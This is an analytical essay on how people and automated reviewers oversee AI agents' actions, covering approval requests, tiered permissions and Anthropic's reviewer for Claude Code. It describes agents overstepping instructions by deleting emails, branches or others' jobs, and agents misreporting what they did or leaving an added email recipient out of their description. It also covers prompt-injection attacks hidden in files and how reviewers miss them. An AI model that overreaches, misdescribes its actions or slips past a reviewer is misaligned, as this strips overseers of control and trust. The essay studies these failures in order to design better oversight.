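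| Harmful requests | d′ | Cost of a miss, in false refusals | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 99 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 1 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 11 | 2 | 1 | 44% | 1.6% |

In the third row, a miss is treated as 99 times as bad as a false refusal. This exactly offsets there being 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, so R is 1 again. The catch rate returns to 84%, but the false refusal rate is 16%.

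For dangerous commands, a ratio of 99 is not extreme. Refusing a harmless command might delay a developer by a minute, while recovering from the loss of a production database can take days. A supervisor who weighed the errors that way should refuse much more often than the second row suggests. The radiologists seem to have done something similar. Given their d′ and false alarm rate in the clinic, the formula implies they treated a missed cancer as roughly 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

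Telling people that misses are serious may only partly work, though. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward favoured one target and frequency favoured another, frequency had the stronger effect.

As the fourth row shows, a request with clearer evidence that raised d′ from 2 to 3 would raise the catch rate from 10% to 49%, even if harm stayed just as rare and approving a harmful action still counted as no worse than blocking a harmless one. A harmful deletion is much easier to tell from a harmless one when the decision package shows that 2,300 paying customers are about to lose their accounts.

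The fifth row shows the effect of sending the supervisor fewer requests. It assumes that an automated reviewer approves 90% of the harmless requests and passes all others to the supervisor. One in 11 of the requests the supervisor sees would then be harmful, and the supervisor would catch 44% of the harmful ones. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because some harmful requests would get past the automated reviewer, and Anthropic's testers did worst on those.

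Another option is to plant harmful requests so that supervisors see them more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven laboratory attempts to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that known test targets with feedback also cut misses, which is one argument for planting harmful requests.

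### Trust in the machine

A supervisor can read a request closely and still approve it because the agent seems to know what it is doing. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on this kind of deference and distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong suggestion, such as a recommended deletion. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as could happen with the file of raw invoices for the auditor.

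In the reviewed studies, both experts and novices made these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. A reminder to "review carefully" is therefore unlikely to help much.

Anchoring also makes people more likely to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as the tendency to agree with an AI system's decision when people see it before forming their own. An approval request always arrives after the agent has decided what to do, so the supervisor starts from the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions are usually right, and each time they are, developers have a little more reason to rely on them.

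Sending fewer requests wouldn't fix automation bias, since a supervisor can defer to the agent even on the only request of the week. The content of the request matters more. A decision package could reduce the bias by including evidence from a source other than the agent, which gives the supervisor grounds to disagree, or worsen it by recommending an option, which the supervisor may anchor on. A supervisor who has lost the skill to judge the evidence may have little choice but to defer.

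### Too many requests in one task

Refactoring one part of a program with Claude Code can produce dozens of approval prompts, according to Wang and colleagues, and each one interrupts the developer's other work. Answering thirty prompts at thirty seconds each would take 15 minutes, which might be longer than the developer expected to spend on the whole task.

Doctors face a similar situation with hospital software, which interrupts them with alerts about drugs and reminders about tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier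 one for the same patient.

Workload made no clear difference, as clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept an alert. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over time, although simple habituation would predict a decline. These findings suggest that in real work, the number of requests within one task and the share that tell people nothing new can matter more than how long people have been seeing the requests. They don't refute the app-store experiment, in which the researchers controlled what people saw.

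These are associations in records, and ignoring a reminder can be the right medical decision. The easy response for clinicians was to dismiss the alert, whereas for a supervisor it is to approve the action, but both responses let the work continue.

A clearer request makes each decision quicker, but it can't help much if there are thirty of them. Removing repeated requests, or combining several steps into one decision, reduces the number. Organisations also have to give supervisors enough time. Gaube and colleagues count time among the conditions for effective oversight, along with the supervisor's skills and the design of the system.

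### Wanting the work to go through

The person who approves an agent's actions is often the person who asked for the work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this user has to pursue a goal while looking for reasons to interrupt it. Refusing delays the task immediately, while the harm from approving is uncertain and may fall on somebody else, such as a customer.

People feel this pressure even in experiments with nothing at stake. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. The students in the app-store experiment also had to install three apps before they were done.

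An employer can create much stronger pressure. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to compare claims with a list of tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match, a company doctor signed off on the denial. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors signed them in batches without opening the patients' files.

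At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. The average was that low because Cigna had organised the work so that it didn't include reading the files, not because a few doctors were tired.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. It said the system checked billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped it pay doctors faster, and that nobody was denied care because the review took place after treatment. But a denied claim can still leave a patient with the bill. In July 2023, members of Cigna's health plans in California sued, alleging that the company had used the software to avoid the individual review by a doctor that the law requires.

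The software in this case applied a fixed list and was much simpler than an AI agent, but the doctors were in the same position as a supervisor answering approval requests. A better screen would not have helped them, because a person can't take in even a good summary in 1.2 seconds. A real review would have required more doctors or fewer cases, and managers who didn't judge success by speed.

### When a quick yes is reasonable

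Some quick approvals don't need fixing. Evans and colleagues think reluctance to report rare things is usually adaptive, because a light in the sky, for example, is probably not a flying saucer. Akhawe and Felt also accept that clicking through a false alarm can be safe and rational.

People have good reason to approve without checking when harmful requests are rare and approving one is no worse than refusing a harmless request. In 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 and the best possible threshold makes about 95 errors. Someone who approves everything makes 100. Careful reading therefore prevents about five errors and takes more than 80 hours at thirty seconds a request.

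Whether careful checking is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed request would do. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a careful supervisor catches 84% of the harmful ones, spending thirty seconds on each request means about ten hours of reading for every harmful action caught. That is well worth it if the action would have deleted the customer database, but not if it would have overwritten a scratch file.

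A developer who sensibly skims routine requests sees the database command in the same kind of box, and can't tell that it is different without reading it. The supervisor may also think that checking isn't worth ten hours of their time, but the 2,300 customers who would lose their accounts may disagree.

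## Which actions should a person have to approve?

Supervisors can safely skim routine approval requests only if the dangerous ones arrive separately. Somebody therefore has to sort an agent's actions before it sends any requests, and decide which can go ahead without a person's approval.

### Sorting actions into tiers

The usual approach is to sort by reversibility and impact, meaning whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were a mistake. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses these to define three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run without a person. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the operator knows about them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The online shop from the earlier example might use the tiers like this:

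| Tier | Kind of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act and log | Easy to undo, little damage | Correct the spelling on an unpublished product page |
| Act, notify and leave time to undo | Moderate damage, reversible for a while | Hide 40 products and tell the manager, who has 24 hours to restore them |
| Stop and ask | Irreversible, or serious damage | Delete 41,200 customer records |

AWS doesn't mention an undo period, but a notice is of little use if the operator can no longer reverse the action. The undo period also has to be long enough for someone to spot the mistake. In the reports of damaged files that Zhong and colleagues collected, one user in ten discovered the damage only later.

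A designer can often move an action to a lower tier by changing the action. The shop could archive customer records for 30 days before deleting them, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. This is often better than an approval request because nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance. It doesn't work for everything, though, because customer data can't be recovered once it has reached a stranger.

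A second page of the same AWS guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lets agents read data freely but requires one reviewer to approve even low-risk changes, many of which would need no approval under the first page. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Requiring approval for low-risk changes could easily lead to the rubber-stamping that the second page itself warns about.

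Letting agents read freely is also risky. In the auditor example, the trouble began when the agent read a supplier's note with hidden instructions, and every later step looked ordinary. Sorting actions by type misses harm that builds up over several steps, as well as differences in circumstances. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one may be a leak, so Anthropic's automated reviewer now checks where the code is going. AWS suggests adding signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. However, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* points out that more detailed categories take more work to maintain.

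Standing permissions can undo the sorting, because clicking "always allow" on one deletion moves later ones of the same kind from the top tier to the bottom. AWS advises limiting each standing permission to a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource, rather than covering every use of a tool, and making it easy to revoke. High-risk actions should be ineligible for standing permission, or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. If nobody answers a request in time, the system should pass it to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

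### When a request is worth its cost

Tiers leave open where "low-risk" ends. A simple cost comparison can help. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L × c > I + F.

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, c is the supervisor's catch rate, and I is the loss from the interruption. F is the expected loss from false refusals, which is the chance that the action is harmless, times the false refusal rate, times the loss from wrongly refusing it.

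Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $50,000, an interruption costs $10, and the supervisor never refuses a harmless request. The expected loss is $50 per action. A supervisor who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, prevents an average of $6.80 of that loss, which is less than the interruption costs. A hypothetical supervisor who catches 60% prevents $30, so asking is clearly worthwhile. Asking breaks even at a catch rate of 20%.

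False refusals raise the catch rate needed to break even. If the supervisor refused 2% of harmless requests and each refusal wasted $100 of work, F would be about $2, and the break-even catch rate would rise to 24%.

A result of "don't ask" doesn't mean the action is safe. With the 13.6% catch rate, $43.20 of the $50 expected loss remains even if the agent asks. If the action is worth less than that to the user, the agent shouldn't take it. Otherwise, the designer can make the action reversible or improve the request so that the supervisor catches more.

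Making an action easier to reverse lowers L, the loss in the formula. If a tested backup reduces L from $50,000 to $500, even a perfect supervisor would save only 50 cents per request.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Asking would be worth $68 even with the low catch rate if p were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, but only 68 cents if p were one in 10,000. Few organisations know which rate applies to their agent, so the formula is more useful for identifying what a decision depends on than for settling close cases. It also doesn't show that customers may bear the $50,000 loss, which is one reason to let someone other than the developer set the rule.

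When an automated reviewer already checks the action, c should be only the share of harm that the person catches and the reviewer misses. In Anthropic's test that share was 0.6 percentage points, so also asking a person would have been worth about 30 cents.

### Each request affects the others

The formula evaluates each request separately, but one person answers them all. Suppose a supervisor gets 20 requests a day, each with an expected loss of $50, and prevents 60% of that loss. Reviewing the requests prevents $600 of expected losses a day and costs $200 in interruptions, a net gain of $400.

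Someone now proposes 20 more requests a day for less dangerous actions, each with an expected loss of $20. At a 60% catch rate, reviewing each request prevents $12 of expected loss, so each passes the test. Together they should add $40 to the net gain.

But suppose that doubling the number of requests lowers the catch rate on all of them to 45%. The original 20 now prevent $450 of losses and the new ones $180. After subtracting $400 for interruptions, the net gain is $230, much less than before. The new requests cause a net loss if the catch rate falls below about 57%, even though each looked worthwhile by itself.

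The 45% is invented, and nobody has measured how the catch rate changes as the same person gets more requests. But the evidence from Anthropic's testers and from the study of hospital alerts suggests that it falls. A designer who wants to add a request should estimate how it will affect the catch rate for the others, or remove a less useful one.

Requests from several agents also compete for the same person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack a piece of information and can either search for it or ask. The paper proves that no rule that treats each agent separately can be optimal, because a question that one agent could have answered itself may delay another agent that needs the person. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.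 It also made sense for agents with other work to ask early, because they could carry on while the person answered. The model concerns delay and assumes that every answer is correct, so it can't show how many bad actions the person would miss.

### A plan, a batch or a single action

A designer can also reduce the number of requests by having each one cover more actions. Of the 21 agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, most of those with approval requests ask about one command or tool call at a time. The coding agent Devin instead asks the user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code. IsolateGPT, a research system, groups related actions into one request.

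Approving a plan takes one decision and lets the supervisor stop the agent if its approach is wrong. But the supervisor is approving a description, which the agent may not follow. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel. The most common agent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one case, the list gave 4 July as the start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

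A batch can show the exact actions while interrupting the supervisor only once. Twenty of the $50,000 actions have a combined expected loss of $1,000. Even if the supervisor's catch rate fell from 13.6% to 5% because there was more to read, one batch request would prevent $50 of expected losses for perhaps $10 or $20 of the supervisor's time. Batches work best when the items are similar enough for an odd one to stand out. The supervisor also needs to be able to reject a single item, because otherwise rejecting a bad action means rejecting the 19 good ones too.

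These forms of approval can be combined. A supervisor could approve the plan, let the agent carry out the reversible steps, and get a separate request before any action that is irreversible or outside the plan. The program running the agent has to compare each action with the plan, because an agent that has misunderstood the plan won't notice when its actions depart from it.

### How often to check a long task

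Zhou and colleagues also studied when people should check an agent's work during a long task. If something looked wrong at the end, participants usually went back to the beginning and inspected each step until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the steps after it. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model for deciding where to put checks. For every possible stretch of work between two checks, the model adds up the time to confirm the result and the expected time to find an error and redo the affected steps. It then works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest total time. For example, if each step succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps in a sequence succeed only about 60% of the time. A single check at the end would lead to a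 search and some repeated work in about four cases out of ten, while a check after every step would mean ten interruptions.

In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant tried both the model's schedule of checks and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred it.

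The experiment compared the schedule with a single check at the end, so it can't show whether the schedule beats asking at every step. The model also minimises time, not harm, and assumes that a person who checks will find the error, but participants in the earlier study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. The schedule suits reversible work because the agent has to be able to redo a step after the check. A payment in the middle of the task needs an approval request beforehand, wherever the model would put the next check.

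### Who decides when to ask

The program that runs the model can apply a fixed rule for when the agent must ask, or the model can decide for itself. A written instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" leaves the decision to the model, as happened with the researcher whose agent deleted her emails. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems often apply users' written policies this way, and consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. If a web page contains hidden instructions that contradict the user's, the same model has to choose which to follow.

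AWS similarly warns that a model rating the risk of a request may have read the same hostile content as the agent, which could cause it to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to make the final decision, with the model's rating as an optional input that the rules check again.

Fixed rules also have a weakness, since they can't take into account what the user meant. One of Anthropic's engineers told an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The engineer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule could block every deletion from the server, but a model could detect the ambiguity and prompt the user to clarify the instruction before forming a plan.

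An agent that requests approval only when it is unsure will act without approval when it is confident but wrong. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the list of running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though the job might have belonged to someone else. Microsoft's Agent Framework can pass a decision to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, but that wouldn't trigger a request if the agent were confident it had picked the right job.

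The safest arrangement is to have fixed rules specify which actions always need approval, and to let the model request approval for other actions but never skip a required request. Each added request takes some of the supervisor's attention, so the model also needs guidance on which uncertainties it can resolve without one.

### How an automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. As the company described it in March 2026, the process has five steps.

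1. A separate check scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files. If the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the check adds a warning before the agent sees it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules let the safest ones through. These include reading files and editing files inside the project, where the user can review and reverse the changes. The program suspends any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code.
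3. Everything else goes to a model that answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is "block", the same model looks again and reasons through the case. It compares the action with more than twenty rules for blocking, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
5. If the second answer is also "block", the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. At the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no person is there to ask.

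The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the content of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. These omissions partly answer the objection that an attacker could fool the reviewer in the same way as the agent. But they also prevent the reviewer from checking where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search result or made it up.

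The two stages make different errors:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents 81 unnecessary blocks per 1,000 ordinary actions, but it also releases about a tenth of the real overreach. Sending the released actions to a person would add dozens of requests, and by these figures each would be only about 1.3 times as likely to be overreach as an average action (10.4% ÷ 8.1%). This estimate is rough because it rests on about five of the 52 cases of overreach.

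Asking supervisors what they have agreed to might be a better use of their time. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user can say what they agreed to better than any model can. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change caused more problems than it solved.

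Anthropic has since changed auto mode so that, for some actions, the reviewer no longer judges whether the user consented. The reviewer is designed never to approve these actions, which include sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of them must run the command personally or leave auto mode.

### The case for replacing routine approval

Anthropic argues, mainly from its test with planted commands, that the reviewer is at least as safe as an ordinary user clicking through prompts. It also hired outside companies to attack the reviewer. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of those attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

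A second company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents through hidden instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models working with the reviewer. However, the test could show little about what the reviewer adds, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with no prompts and no reviewer.

Fewer interruptions also have a commercial benefit. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

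In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Lyons (2026) interviewed Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, for the technology news site The Register. Brandwine argues that people are "not terribly consistent" and that their reviews get worse when they have to approve agents' actions repeatedly. According to *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, Clubic's French account of the interview, he compares this to hospital staff who stop reacting to alarms after too many false ones. He thinks the decline can go unnoticed for much longer with agents, because no serious incident immediately follows to correct it.

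Brandwine's second argument is that an agent should be told why an action was refused. An agent told to upgrade a database may treat deleting it as a valid step, even with no attacker involved. If a person refuses without giving a reason, as with a simple "no" button, the agent looks for another way to the same goal. Amazon got better results when it explained the reason, such as the effect on live systems, and Brandwine recommends putting that constraint in the original instructions.

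Amazon prefers automated permission policies, which limit what an agent can do regardless of who is watching. It also gives each agent its own identity, so its logs show which agent took an action, separately from the employee who started it. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Brandwine, but their positions vary more in Clubic's account. Google Cloud's chief operating officer expects agents to handle most routine security work under human supervision, while IBM's executives want people to remain accountable at every stage without approving every action.

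Amazon still uses human approval. After a series of outages, it began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI generated code*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes this as putting people back in the loop. The two policies are compatible if the senior engineer has a complete change to examine and enough time to examine it. If senior engineers have to approve dozens of changes a day, Brandwine's criticism applies to them too.

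### Objections

The reviewer still misses things, and an agent that works for hours without interruption gives it many more actions to judge. Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of the reviewer could stop. A software package includes instructions to download some files with a certain program before running the tests. The program has a harmless-sounding name but sends the user's data to an attacker. Most people would probably approve that command too, so asking them wouldn't help much. Willison concludes that agents shouldn't have access to data or tools that could do harm.

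A model that checks another model may also share its blind spots. In March the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was judging the actions of another, and both may misread an instruction in the same way. Adding a person doesn't reliably fix this, since Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the reviewer missed. A fixed rule or a restriction on access is a better second layer because it fails for different reasons.

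The published tests also cover only Claude Code. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Many users of those apps are not developers, and an agent doing their work may overreach in ways that the coding tests didn't include.

Another objection is that accountability is less clear when a model approves an action. If an agent deletes a customer's account after a person approves it, the customer can at least find out who made the decision. If a model approved it, responsibility could fall on the user, the employer or the vendor. But a signature doesn't prove that anyone exercised judgement, as Cigna's batches of signed denials showed. Holding someone responsible for an agent's actions is fair only if that person could have set its limits or had a real chance to stop it.

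Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. Despite the result of its own test, this can make sense when the possible loss is large enough. If the possible loss is $5 million and the chance of harm is still one in 1,000, the expected loss is $5,000. A person who catches only the additional 0.6% then prevents about $28 of losses on average, which is more than the $10 the interruption costs.

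That calculation assumes that the person's check is added to the automated one. In Claude Code, the automated reviewer replaces approval prompts, so a developer who switches to manual approval loses its protection. A person with the testers' catch rate would prevent $680 of the $5,000 expected loss, while the reviewer, with its 89% catch rate, would prevent $4,450. Switching reduces the expected loss only if the developer catches more than the reviewer would. A careful expert examining one important change might do that, but a design that ran both checks on such changes wouldn't depend on the expert outperforming the reviewer.

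Some customers in Vorwerck's article already make exceptions. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, approves each action by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be, and says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Kai Zhou at the autonomous-driving company Nuro uses the automated reviewer for all his coding, but he reads each comment Claude writes on a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set the reviewer not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. A wrong message may cost little money, but it can't be undone once someone has read it.

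## What should an approval request show the supervisor?

Even when a designer sorts an agent's actions carefully, some will still need a person's decision, such as sending a message that can't be recalled. To decide, the supervisor has to know what the user originally allowed, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how its earlier steps affect the result. According to Hossain and colleagues, a conventional prompt shows only part of this. They built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows all of it, and tested it against simpler screens.

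### One email on four screens

Their main example is the auditor email from the first section. The user allowed the agent to send only summary totals, but the agent asks to send `report.csv`, which contains raw invoice rows.

A conventional prompt would describe this briefly, perhaps as "send the report to the auditor". A more detailed one would add the email tool, the file name and the auditor's address. Those details would expose a wrong recipient, which Hossain and colleagues call a local violation because it is visible in the action itself. Those details don't help here because the tool, file and recipient all look right. The email is a cumulative violation, which a supervisor can recognise only by connecting it to earlier steps.

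A third screen adds the user's restriction and a log of every event in time order. The supervisor now has all the facts, because one log entry records that the agent selected raw rows. But they have to find that entry among up to a dozen steps and work out that those rows ended up in the attachment.

The Ledger contains the same facts as the log but connects them, following four principles:

- **Restate the instruction.** The user's restriction appears at the top, word for word, so the supervisor doesn't have to rely on memory or on a paraphrase.
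- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a program that records what the agent does.
- **State the combined consequence.** Directly above the buttons is the sentence "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", followed by a statement that the email would send it to the auditor.
- **Link every claim to evidence.** The supervisor can open the log entries behind the statement. If evidence is missing, the screen marks the gap.

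The supervisor has to compare the consequence with the restriction, since the screen doesn't label the email a violation. Omitting that label also kept the experiment fair, because the label would have given Ledger users information that log users lacked.

### What the experiment found

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each screen. After two practice requests, each person decided on 12 more, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. The d′ values below are calculated from the two approval rates.

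| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33.2 s |

People given more information refused more requests, both harmful and legitimate, but they also got better at telling the two apart. People using the Ledger refused 14% of legitimate requests. With the sensitivity (d′) measured for the conventional prompt, they would have had to refuse about 29% to catch as many harmful ones.

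Most of the improvement came from supplying the evidence rather than organising it. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the Ledger. After Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the estimated reduction from organising the evidence was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organising it may have made no difference. A team that can build only one thing should show the user's restriction and the relevant history.

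The evidence that organising saves time is slightly better. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, though the interval runs from almost nothing to 11 seconds. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), but that difference could be due to chance. People found both screens more demanding than the conventional prompt, scoring the log 44 and the Ledger 43 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for the prompt.

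Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the Ledger than with the conventional prompt. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the catch rates stay the same, that is about 15 hours of extra reading for each additional harmful action caught. The full package therefore makes sense for actions that can do serious damage, but not for routine ones.

The catch rates probably won't hold when harmful requests are rarer, though, because half the requests in the experiment were harmful. By the earlier formula for the best threshold, a supervisor with a d′ of 1.8 who sees one harmful request in 100 and considers both errors equally bad would catch about 5% of harmful requests, compared with 76% in the experiment. A supervisor who considered misses worse than false refusals would catch more, but would also refuse more harmless requests.

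When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen, the Ledger and the log. The numbers are small, but a single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram of the path or a step-by-step derivation.

### Faster checking and false confidence

An easier display can also make people more confident when they are wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how to present an agent's trace, the record of its steps. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company and an agent that operated a web browser. In the second and third studies, participants judged finished answers, so the results may not carry over fully to approval before an action.

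The first study used an ordinary trace, with a description of each step and occasional summaries. One task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

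The third study compared the ordinary display with one that linked the specification to the full trace. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the linked display and 271 with the ordinary one. Their overall accuracy was 77.1% with the linked display and 72.9% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the linked display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. All of these figures are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

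Confidence matched accuracy a little better with the Ledger than with the log, which seems to contradict this. The difference may come from the source of the facts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based their summaries on the agent's own trace, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. The statements in the Ledger experiment were always correct. Neither study tested whether people notice when an organised display is wrong, and Hossain and colleagues say this needs to be tested next.

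The list of assumptions is still worth including in an approval request. Participants praised it, and some used it to find errors. They also wanted a display to separate information that the agent couldn't find from information that contradicted its answer. When the agent interrupted them for approval, several wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting.

### Who should write the request

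The simplest design is to let the agent describe its own action. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites an observation that coding agents write the descriptions in their own approval dialogs. But an agent that has misunderstood the task will repeat the misunderstanding in its description, and an agent under an attacker's control may describe a different action from the one it would take.

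An agent can unintentionally misreport what it has done. In the first trace study, a participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, but the basket contained two. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that users currently have to trust such reports or inspect the trace themselves. It recommends providing evidence from the surrounding system, such as screenshots or short video replays.

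*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much it matters who writes an approval request, using 15 language models as reviewers. The models judged 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that a separate program had built from the actual tool call. In one case, the agent added an email recipient the user hadn't asked for and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the action when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

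The models also refused 16% of harmless actions with the card and none with the description. Most of those refusals happened because the researchers had replaced the text of messages and files with placeholders, and the models objected to sending a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The experiment included no people, so it didn't measure how many harmful actions a human supervisor would catch, but a human supervisor can't notice a recipient that the request leaves out either.

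A program can fill in most of the request without the agent's help. It can copy the user's instruction from the original message and the exact action from the tool call. If a model selects the relevant passage of the message, the program can check that the user wrote it, as the system in *Intent Contracts* (2026) does.

The card in the study by Kodathala and colleagues lists every recipient in its title, replaces invisible characters with visible codes, marks where it has shortened a long value, and keeps labels chosen by the agent separate from the card's own. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) adds that the harness, the program around the model that runs its tools, should show its own warning before anything the agent wrote. Joshi's rules come mainly from building one harness.

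The agent's explanation may still be useful, for example to show that it has misunderstood the goal, and AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. But in the simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a simulated reviewer that believed whatever the agent wrote let 54% of attacks through even with the trusted card, the same share as without it. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The explanation made almost no difference to the language models, and nobody tested people. A reasonable compromise is to put the explanation at the bottom of the request, collapsed by default and labelled as unverified.

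### A program can be wrong too

Stating the consequence is harder than copying a command, because the program has to know where data came from. The monitor behind the Ledger does this by tracking lineage. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ ancestry(input 2) ∪ …

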